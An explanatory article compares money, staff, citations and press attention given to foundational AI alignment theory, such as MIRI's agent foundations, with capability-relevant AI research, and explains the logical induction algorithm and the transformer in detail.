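# Funding and public attention for foundational alignment research compared with capability-relevant AI research

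## What is being compared, and how attention is measured

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Some of this work is mathematical and philosophical, and develops theories of reasoning, choice and what makes something an agent, usually without reference to a particular machine. Other AI research aims to make systems more capable, and some theorists hold that it receives too large a share of the effort. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that significant effort was going into the capabilities of AI systems and comparatively little into aligning systems smarter than people. They were setting out their own research programme, so their statement does not settle the question. Counts of money, citations and headlines can help explain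 why attention differs, but whether it should differ is a separate question, since people may neglect a theory because it produces no useful results.

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI began in 2000 and was the main center for this kind of theory from 2013 to 2024. By its own account, it concentrated on foundational mathematical problems between 2013 and 2018, and its priority now is to warn the public about artificial superintelligence and argue for a halt to AI development.

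Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. By its own account, it began working on AI safety in 2015. It has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Three kinds of research

Foundational research is mathematical or philosophical work on what reasoning, agency and alignment are, with no tie to any existing AI system. One branch, agent foundations, began at MIRI and studies idealised agents. It covers logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements one has not yet proved or refuted), decision theory (which choice is rational given an agent's beliefs and goals), agents that model themselves, and agents that are part of the world they reason about. The essay *My research agenda in agent foundations*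 compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church-Turing thesis, which did the same for the limits of computing. It says the foundations are still lacking.

Naturalised induction is a representative problem in foundational alignment research. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that receives one bit at a time from its environment and has to predict the next. The learner considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It is outside the world it is learning about, much like Alexei, a character in *Embedded Agency* (2019) who plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. A real machine is part of the world it is learning about, so Soares and Fallenstein ask which possible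 environments contain the agent, what "simple" means among those environments, and how to score the agent's performance. An answer would consist of definitions and perhaps a theorem, as it did for logical induction, a later MIRI result on logical uncertainty, and would not require running programs or experiments.

Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect existing models. For example, a researcher who wants a truthful language model can test whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, then train it until the two agree.

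Capability-relevant research is research that helps people build more capable or more useful AI systems, whatever its authors intended. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, is a clear example.

A result can be both foundational and capability-relevant, because "foundational" describes a method and "capability-relevant" describes a use. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and then work backwards from the ends. No machine can build the full tree, so Shannon's solution was purely theoretical, but trees and backtracking became the conceptual tools of computer chess. Soares and Fallenstein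 wanted to develop the same sort of foundations for general intelligence. Such a theory might well help everyone who wants a stronger AI, just as Shannon's ideas helped everyone who wanted a stronger chess program.

Empirical alignment work also overlaps with capability-relevant work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, belongs to both categories, as does some work on truthfulness. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that a model can become more truthful by becoming more honest, becoming better calibrated, or getting more answers right, and the last of these is an ordinary gain in capability.

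### Two kinds of relevance

A result can matter to people building AI systems now or to the safety of systems that do not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein made this distinction when they chose their problems. They wanted "focused" tools, which help design aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general, because they feared that powerful systems might arrive before anyone knew how to use them safely. They also wanted problems that were tractable, uncrowded and unsafe to delegate to an AI. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because an active community was already working on it. An agenda chosen this way starts with few other researchers and few users, which explains some of the builders' indifference to it.

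Hendrycks and Mazeika make this distinction measurable by comparing models on a safety test and on general capability, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. A researcher could turn model A into model B, which does better on the safety test at the same level of capability, or into model C, which does better on both. They call the added capability in C a capabilities externality. For a whole line of research, the term means a speed-up of AI development that comes from work done for another purpose, such as safety. They say that C's effect on overall safety is less clear than B's, because a more capable system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

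Research can be relevant to safety, to capabilities, to both or to neither. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a broad body of data before it learns its particular task, is relevant to both because it makes models more accurate and more robust. A plain gain in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, mainly advances capabilities. It also tends to improve anomaly detection (the ability to notice inputs unlike those in the training data), but Hendrycks and Mazeika give no safety credit for this, since the model is no safer than it would have been by default. A method that improves anomaly detection without changing accuracy helps safety and does little for capabilities. Naturalised induction would belong in the same category if MIRI's reasoning holds. Some theory will presumably help with neither.

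Evidence for the two kinds of research arrives at different speeds. Engineers find out within months whether a new technique improves their models, while the relevance of foundational alignment research to later systems is a forecast. Soares and Fallenstein said that formally understanding a system means knowing exactly what problem it should solve and knowing why this particular system will solve it. They granted that the second part must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. Until then, supporters of the theory can offer analogies such as Shannon's work on chess, but sceptics have no decisive test of whether the theory will be relevant.

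Even where tests exist, a safety label on research is weak evidence of what the research is good for. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with models' general capabilities and found that many were strongly correlated, so a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper also found that it was hard to predict which benchmarks would show this correlation. Sorting grants, staff or papers into "safety" and "capabilities" by title has the same problem.

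### Money and staff

The first measure of attention is how much money or working time people spend on a kind of research. Figures for money usually come from grants, because large funders publish them. The unit for working time is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among several part-time workers.

Grant data leave out what companies spend on their own research, which is a large and systematic omission. Coefficient Giving argues that the rewards for advancing AI capabilities go quickly to the companies at the frontier, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people, which makes safety a natural cause for philanthropists. If so, companies fund capabilities research for profit while philanthropists fund safety research, and a table of grants shows mainly the philanthropic part. The table also omits the safety teams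 that companies employ.

Outsiders can estimate a company's safety spending by multiplying the size of its safety team by an assumed cost per employee, but they have to guess both figures, and the cost of computing is harder still to guess. An engineer who trains large models can use computing worth several salaries, while a theorist needs little beyond a salary, so a tenfold gap in funding could correspond to a much smaller gap in staff.

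Grant totals also have smaller faults. Recording a five-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded makes funding appear to rise sharply and then fall, and money that one fund passes to another can be counted twice. Staff counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both product work and safety work.

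### Citations

A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it as a reference. It is the easiest measure to look up, but comparing counts across fields can mislead because citation habits differ so much. The average paper in cell biology may collect more than ten times as many citations as the average paper in mathematics, according to *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (2012).

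Eugene Garfield, who helped create the impact factor used to rank journals, explained in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* (2006) that a field's average citations per paper depend on citation density, the number of references in a typical paper, and on the age of the literature that papers cite. Having more researchers in a field such as cell biology does not raise the average, because more authors produce more citations but also more papers to share them. Larger fields do, however, produce more "super-cited" papers. Garfield's extreme example is the Lowry method, a laboratory technique for measuring protein, with 300,000 citations. Only 0.5% of the 38 million items in the citation record for 1900 to 2005 had more than 200.

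The size of the citing field has little effect on how often the average paper is cited, but a large effect on citations to famous papers. Comparing the best-known paper of a small field with that of a huge one therefore means comparing extremes. Citations also often reflect use, as when a biologist who measures protein with the Lowry method cites it whether or not she finds its ideas interesting.

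Field-normalised citations correct for the differences in averages. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, give the most straightforward version:

normalised score = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

A score of 1 means the paper is average for its field. For example, a hypothetical theory paper with 60 citations in a field where the average is 5 scores 60 ÷ 5 = 12. A hypothetical engineering paper from the same year has 600 citations, ten times as many, but the average in its field is 100, so it scores 600 ÷ 100 = 6, half as much as the theory paper.

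The weakness of this method is that a paper's score depends on how its field is defined. If a cataloguer moves the theory paper into a broader category where the average is 30 and leaves the engineering paper where it is, the theory paper's score becomes 2 and the order of the two reverses, though neither has gained a citation. Waltman and van Eck regard the choice of level as a normative decision with no objectively right answer. In their example, the field narrows from information science to scientometrics, then to citation analysis, and then to empirical and theoretical papers on citation analysis. If the empirical papers get more citations, one analyst can conclude that they have more impact, while another can treat theory as its own subfield, which removes the difference from the scores. If the fields keep narrowing, eventually there is nothing left to measure. Comparing alignment theory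 with machine learning involves the same choice, and a low average for theory papers may be what the comparison was meant to find.

Waltman's earlier survey, *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), describes work in which normalised scores changed depending on how broadly analysts defined the fields. It also reports a stricter view, that a paper can be meaningfully compared only with a small number of others on closely similar themes. Such papers may be hard to find for a young branch of theory.

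The Web of Science sorts journals into about 250 categories, while the Leiden Ranking of universities groups individual papers into about 4,000 fields based on which papers cite each other. A scheme that classifies journals has no natural place for work published elsewhere, such as Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which came out as a MIRI technical report. Some analysts avoid fields altogether and give a citation less weight the more references the citing paper has. In a simple version, a citation from a paper with 50 references counts for one fiftieth. This corrects for citation density but not for how many people are in a position to cite the paper.

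### Press and public reception

The third measure is attention outside the research community, which covers news stories, broadcast appearances, book reviews, and what the public has heard of or worries about. It is the least precise of the three because it has no standard unit. A count of news stories treats a front-page investigation the same as a passing mention, and an admiring profile the same as a mocking one.

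Coverage also follows events more than research. In its account of its own history, MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT with starting a much wider discussion of extinction risk from AI in 2023. This is one organisation's recollection, not a measurement of press coverage, but it describes a product launch, rather than a new argument, drawing attention to an old worry. Story counts from just before and just after such a launch could differ greatly even if the research stayed the same.

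Another error is to count mentions of an organisation as mentions of its research. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, highlights a Fox News segment that connected Mythos, an Anthropic model, to broader concerns about advanced AI. A news search for MIRI would pick up coverage of this sort, but such coverage is not evidence of public interest in decision theory or naturalised induction.

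## Money and staff by research area

About one in 75 people working full-time on technical AI safety works on agent foundations, according to the most detailed count available, which Stephen McAleese made in September 2025 for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Several readers told him that he had missed a large part of the field. Counts of papers and grants give different proportions, and the grants are changing quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to commit almost three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025.

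### Staff

McAleese searched for organisations with Google's AI tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He found 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs in technical work, about twice his estimate of 300 for 2022. He estimated another 500 FTEs in policy, governance and advocacy, which he listed separately.

Each organisation is assigned to one category. The agent foundations category has three active organisations: CORAL with 2 full-time equivalent staff, Dovetail Research with 5 and Orthogonal with 1.

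agent foundations share = (2 + 5 + 1) ÷ 604 = 1.3%

The Alignment Research Center, with 4 FTEs, has its own category, "theoretical AI safety research". Its researchers look for formal explanations of how neural networks behave, so their work is mathematical but closer to existing systems. Including these 4 FTEs raises the share to 12 ÷ 604, or 2.0%. McAleese lists organisations with 122 FTEs under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and organisations with 100 FTEs under evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave.

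McAleese lists MIRI in the table with 10 FTEs but marks its technical work as closed in 2024 and excludes it from the total of 604. If MIRI were still active, agent foundations would have had 18 FTEs out of 614, or 2.9%, so MIRI's change of plan removed more than half of the people in this category. The non-technical list also includes MIRI, with 5 FTEs in advocacy.

The main objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, who argued that McAleese had really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". He said the list left out many university researchers who work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. He also said that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table. McAleese accepted that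 he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that he would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

Counting the missing people would probably lower agent foundations' share, since university groups and company laboratories mostly work with existing models. The count may also miss some theorists, such as a philosopher who works on decision theory in a university department or a mathematician living on a small personal grant. Adding about two dozen such theorists, and nobody else, would bring the share up to 5%. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but it is very unlikely to be so far off that agent foundations actually employs a large part of the AI safety workforce.

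Assigning each organization to a single category also miscounts some staff. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards interpretability, although the company also works on safeguards, monitoring and several other subjects. A theorist employed there would count as interpretability staff.

### Papers

The shallow review of technical AI safety, a yearly survey, avoids this problem by sorting work by research agenda instead of by employer. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers collected preprints that mention AI safety or AI alignment in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish informally. They gathered more than 3,000 links and kept about 800, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition. They attribute the increase partly to growth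 in the field and partly to a more thorough search.

The review gives a rough staff estimate and a list of papers for most agendas. The nine agendas the reviewers class as theory appear below, followed by three that deal with existing models.

| Research agenda | What researchers do | Papers | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Formalise agency, optimisation and decision-making | 10 | none given |
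| Natural abstractions | Explain how learning systems form concepts, and when two systems share them | 10 | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Predict properties of future AI, such as power-seeking, from formal models | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Study what would make an AI accept correction | 9 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Prepare for AI that runs on a different computational basis from today's | 7 | 1–10 |
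| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 6 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of what a neural network does | 5 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process works given enough resources | 4 | 5–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study whether an agent that modifies itself stays aligned | 4 | 1–10 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into separately meaningful features | 44 | 50–100 |
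| Reverse engineering | Break a model into working components and test what each one does | 33 | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors that block misuse while a model is running | 6 | 100 or more |

The nine theory agendas have 65 papers between them, roughly one in twelve of the links in the review. This is several times their share of staff in McAleese's table, partly because the review's theory section is much broader than agent foundations. It is also partly because theorists often post their results on forums, which the reviewers searched thoroughly.

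Paper counts are also a poor guide to the amount of work in an applied area. Safeguards has at least 100 FTEs but only 6 papers, fewer papers than natural abstractions, which has at most 10 FTEs. Agent foundations also has more papers than safeguards, with far fewer staff. AI companies build safeguards into their products and have little reason to tell attackers exactly how their filters work.

Eight of the theory agendas have staff estimates, which add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. Even the low end is above McAleese's 12, but the sum counts some people more than once. For example, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents. The reviewers say that people and work can appear under several agendas, and that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance.

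The review may also miss early-stage foundational work. The reviewers write on its *Methodology* page that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. A theorist who spends a year looking for the right definition may have nothing to list. The reviewers did not collate funding figures, so those have to come from other sources.

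### Grants

An analysis of Open Philanthropy's public grants in October 2024 found $28 million for technical AI safety that year, with 68% going to evaluations. This left about $9 million for all other technical work, including theory. The total was too low, since Open Philanthropy itself put its technical spending for 2024 at about $50 million. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $168 million for 2024. This figure also includes security and field-building, which covers training programmes and other ways of bringing people into the field. It is six times the first total because the two counts cover different categories and were made at different dates.

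Commitments in these three areas rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will carry out "rigorous alignment research". The shallow review lists Irving among the researchers on asymptotic guarantees, so some of this money will probably pay for mathematics. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million grant that will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

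These two grants total about $170 million. They weaken the claim that funders will not pay for mathematical work on alignment, although neither is a grant for agent foundations, and Resolution may spend much of its money on experiments. The staff and paper counts above are from 2025, so they do not reflect either grant.

According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the funder's public database is missing several grants, so it can't be used to fully divide the funder's money by research area. It omits the grants to Resolution and to Tsimerman's institute, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that runs experiments on controlling AI systems. Manifund is a platform for public grant proposals, and its bulletin estimates what each of 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The estimates add up to about $570 million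 for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, and much of the 2026 money is only planned. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total but had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026.

Programmes specifically for foundational questions are tiny by comparison. The Corrigibility Research Fund planned to award at least $200,000 in 2026 for research on AI systems that accept correction. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, which suggests that more people want to do this kind of work than there are paid places. The fund has paid another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, does not publish the size of its grants. Theorists also receive money from general funds, so these sums understate the total spent on foundational work.

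The broadest collection of grant data is Trace, also from Manifund. *Announcing Trace* describes a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, covering more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. The database includes rough estimates for funders that do not report their donations. Users can divide the funding by cause area, but Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the tags and that they may be inaccurate. One wrong tag on a large grant could greatly change the total for a small area such as agent foundations.

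A smaller dataset, compiled by one author, shows that dividing funding by subject can be very misleading. It contains 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth $764 million. Field-building received $326 million of this, evaluations about $97 million, and interpretability only about $1 million. Interpretability employs 122 people, so it must have more support than this. Donors often fund a whole organisation without naming a subject, and companies pay their own researchers.

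Investors also pay for some of this work. The same author recorded about $268 million of venture capital in five safety start-ups, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. The other four work on AI security. Investors expect a return, which a company can earn by selling a tool that inspects or protects a model. It is much harder to see what product a company could base on a theorem about idealised agents.

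The dataset shows more grant money per paper for agent foundations than the average for the field, but this doesn't necessarily mean the area is generously funded. The author found papers by keyword search, and few papers before 2024 use the phrase "agent foundations". The ratio therefore compares grants for an old line of research with only the papers that use its fairly new name.

In the same dataset, "foundations and strategy", a group that includes agent foundations, forecasting and broad thinking about humanity's future, falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The number of events in this group hardly changed while the rest of the field grew. It had six of the nine events in the early period and about five of the 82 events other than grants and investments in the later one. The author warns that these counts reflect how much was recorded, and recent years have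 had more thorough searches.

A research area's share of staff can also differ from its share of money because some kinds of research cost more per person. In tax returns available by 2023, MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, while Redwood Research's were 3.3 times its wages. If every researcher earned $150,000, a theorist would cost $240,000 a year at MIRI's ratio, and an experimenter would cost $495,000 at Redwood's. If McAleese's 8 people in agent foundations cost the lower amount and the other 596 the higher one, agent foundations would have 1.3% of the staff but about 0.6% of the money. A funder who treated every researcher equally would therefore spend about twice as much per person on experiments, which could look like a preference for them.

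The same difference in cost can make theory look more common among charities. *GiveWell for AI Safety*, a short survey of organisations for donors, attributes the prevalence of theoretical work among them to the computing needs of empirical research, which favour for-profit companies. The survey found only six organisations that were actively seeking donations, most of them with fewer than 10 full-time-equivalent staff. A donor who looks only at groups like these could conclude that theory is well represented, because most of the experimental work is done elsewhere and does not need the donor's money.

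Funding totals also depend on how theory is defined. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants, includes one to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computing a problem requires. A total for theory would include this grant along with Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, but a total for agent foundations would exclude it because the work falls outside that field.

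### Spending by industry

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan a combined $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That averages almost $2 billion a day, slightly more than the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The annual total is about 260 times the $2.8 billion that Trace records for all years since 2003.

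These ratios do not compare safety research with capability-relevant research. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, which last for several years. The companies use much of this capacity to answer customers' requests, run search and advertising, and rent computing to other businesses. They use only part of it to train new models or run experiments, and some of those experiments are on safety.

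Capital spending also leaves out most of what a research group costs. Companies generally record researchers' salaries as operating expenses, so the $725 billion might include little of the spending on a team that designed a new kind of neural network, apart from the machines it used. Grants to safety organisations, by contrast, pay mainly for salaries, offices and rented computing. A fair comparison would need each company's spending on AI research, split between capabilities and safety, but companies do not normally publish that split.

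Outside estimates of what companies spend on safety are old and uncertain. A 2023 estimate based on the size of safety teams put the combined spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It probably left out much of the cost of computing. The present total is likely to be higher, since McAleese's later table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, compared with the 10 to 40 assumed in the 2023 estimate.

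Even on the very cautious assumption that only 1% of the four companies' capital spending went to research that makes AI more capable, that research would receive $7.25 billion, about four times the expected giving to AI safety of every kind in 2026. Agent foundations would receive a small part of that giving. At the $240,000 per person assumed above, its 8 FTEs would cost about $1.9 million a year, less than the four companies plan to spend on capital every minute and a half.

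## Logical induction and the transformer: two papers and their citations

In September 2016, five researchers at MIRI published *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a partial solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. It gave an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Nine months later, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It introduced the transformer, a neural network that translated text better than its rivals and took less time to train. The papers are almost the same age, so their ages explain very little of the difference in how often people cite them.

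### Uncertainty about mathematics

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running but can't say what it will output. The input might depend on a coin toss she didn't see. Or the program might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and she hasn't done the calculation. In the first case she has to look at the coin, but in the second she can find the answer just by thinking for longer.

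Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but not uncertainty about a digit of pi. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Every statement implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

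### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Prices change once a day, while a slow "deductive process" adds proved statements to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

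A trader is a computer program that buys and sells these shares. Each day it produces a strategy that sets how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at any given prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This excludes programs whose running time doubles every day.

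In one of their examples, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader with a grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach buys four shares of the first statement, sells three of the second and sells one of the conjecture:

cost = 4 × 90 − 3 × 5 − 1 × 98 = 247 cents

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, these holdings are worth $3 and the trader gains 53 cents. If it is false, they are worth $4 and the trader gains $1.53.

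A trader "exploits" the market only if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited, so a single good trade is not enough. Gains and losses are judged by every assignment of true and false that the proved statements have not yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it spent in the first nine days. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

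The logical induction criterion rules this out:

a market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it

The criterion is a weaker version of the condition in Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's "Dutch book" argument for probability theory. They argued that a rational person's probabilities never let a bookmaker offer her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. This condition is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker can win by knowing a theorem that she doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookmaker to efficient strategies and allow losses as long as the bookmaker can't make them grow without limit while risking only a limited amount.

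### How the algorithm sets its prices

It is not obvious that any market meets this criterion, so most of the work is constructing one. The algorithm starts with a list of all polynomial-time traders. It can't determine in advance which programs are fast enough, so it pairs every program with every possible time limit and stops the program when it reaches the limit.

Next, it gives each trader a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget. It then adds all these versions together into one very large trader, with smaller weights for those further down the list:

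weight of trader number k with a budget of b dollars = 1/2^(k+b)

On day n, only the first n traders take part. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of each trader's bets, and the rest of its bets can lose at most $2 in total, so if any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

The algorithm then looks for prices that limit the combined trader's gain to 50 cents on day 1, with the limit halving each day after that. These gains add up to less than $1 however long the market runs. The combined trader therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders it combines.

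Such prices might not exist if traders' orders could jump suddenly as prices changed. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so a trader should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so a trader should sell. If the trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it trades at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the price. An order that changes continuously from buying to selling must be zero at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many statements at once.

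### A distant digit of pi

Statements of the form "the digit of pi at position N is a 7" are easy to write down but very hard to check when N runs through a series of positions that grows so quickly that no computer can reach the digits in time.

Suppose the market prices these statements at 15 cents and about one in ten turns out to be true. A trader who sells 100 shares receives $15 and eventually owes about $10. At 5 cents, the trader could buy 100 shares for $5 and eventually collect about $10. Either mistake would let the trader profit forever, with limited risk if it waits for old bets to settle before making many new ones, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $0 or $1.

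The general theorem covers any series of statements that are efficient to write down and possible to settle. If a proportion p of them are true, and no efficient method that can also consult the market's prices picks out a group with a different proportion, then

price of statement n on day n → p as n grows

When the theorem is applied to pi, the 10% price depends on the assumption that pi has no pattern an efficient trader could find. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of pi's decimal expansion in the long run.

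A second theorem, provability induction, deals with patterns that do exist. If a program can efficiently write out a series of statements that are all provable, then

price of statement n on day n → $1 as n grows

This holds even if the proofs take far longer than n days to find. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no single proof covers every input. After enough cases, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1 by day n, long before anyone could run the program on that input. To prove this, they imagine a trader who buys a share whenever the price falls noticeably below $1, then waits for the statement to be proved. If the price kept falling that low, the trader would profit forever.

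Other theorems concern a market's prices for statements about its own future prices. Roughly, a statement's probability today is at least 95%, given that its price will later be above 95 cents. This kind of self-trust matters in agent foundations because an agent that can improve its own reasoning needs some reason to trust its later conclusions. Kurt Gödel and others showed in the 1930s that systems based purely on proof cannot have strong forms of self-trust.

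Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it to meet only two, and the other ten follow from those: a computer can carry it out, and nobody can efficiently exploit it. The missing properties include efficiency and growing certainty in a general law as more examples confirm it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the second of these is incompatible with two of the other properties.

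### Why nobody can use the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm finds each day's prices by trying possible lists of prices one after another until one works. It tests each list against every way of assigning true or false to the statements in the combined trader's orders. For 100 statements there are 2^100 assignments, about 10^30, and the number of traders grows every day. The paper gives no running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the prices.

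The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and even with a faster search, no program could calculate how long that takes. Such a program would give, for every provable statement and any margin of error, the day after which the statement's price stays within that margin of $1. People could then use it to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible.

The criterion also places no requirement on any particular day, so these theorems give no guarantee to an engineer who needs a probability by a deadline. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and left the other days' prices unchanged, the market would still be a logical inductor.

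### The transformer

A transformer represents each word of a sentence as lists of numbers and uses a method called attention to combine information from different words. Earlier translation systems also used attention. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), RNNSearch achieved a breakthrough in machine translation by combining attention with a recurrent network, which reads words in order. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention in the transformer but removed the recurrent network.

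The formula, as it appears in *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper on open-source translation software, is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for the whole sentence. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K compares every query with every key and gives a score for each pair of words. The network divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key, to stop long lists from producing very large scores. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for each word is the weighted average of all the values. In "the cup broke when it fell", the network can give "cup" a large weight when processing "it".

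A recurrent network must process the ninth word before the tenth. A transformer in training can compare all pairs of words at the same time, because no comparison depends on the result of another. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once.

Vaswani and colleagues tested their network on a standard set of translations from 2014, using BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The network scored 28.4 translating English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and 41.8 translating English to French, a record for a single model. The French model trained in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, using a small fraction of the computation needed for the best earlier models. The network also parsed English sentences well, which suggested it was useful for more than translation.

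### What readers could do with each paper

A reader with eight GPUs could build the network from the transformer paper, train it, and compare its score with the published one within about a week. She could also try it on another task. She didn't need to know why it worked or care about translation. If her version was better than what she had been using, she had a reason to keep it and cite the paper.

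*Logical Induction* offered readers nothing useful to run. They could prove that logical inductors have some further property, usually by designing a trader that would profit if the property failed. They could study how much computing time a market needs to reach good prices quickly, which Garrabrant and colleagues suggest as a source of open problems. Or they could use a logical inductor as a model of an ideal reasoner in a larger theory, much as theorists already used Solomonoff's ideal learner. Each of these requires training in logic and an interest in idealised agents.

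This difference is enough to produce a very large gap in citations even if both papers are excellent. The gap doesn't show that logical induction is unimportant for the safety of later AI systems.

### How mathematicians received logical induction

In *New paper*, its announcement of 12 September 2016, MIRI described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". A week later Qiaochu Yuan wrote on the n-Category Café, a mathematics blog, that he was excited by the paper's ideas and hoped mathematicians would give them more attention. He speculated that logical induction might help explain the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians already make about difficult conjectures.

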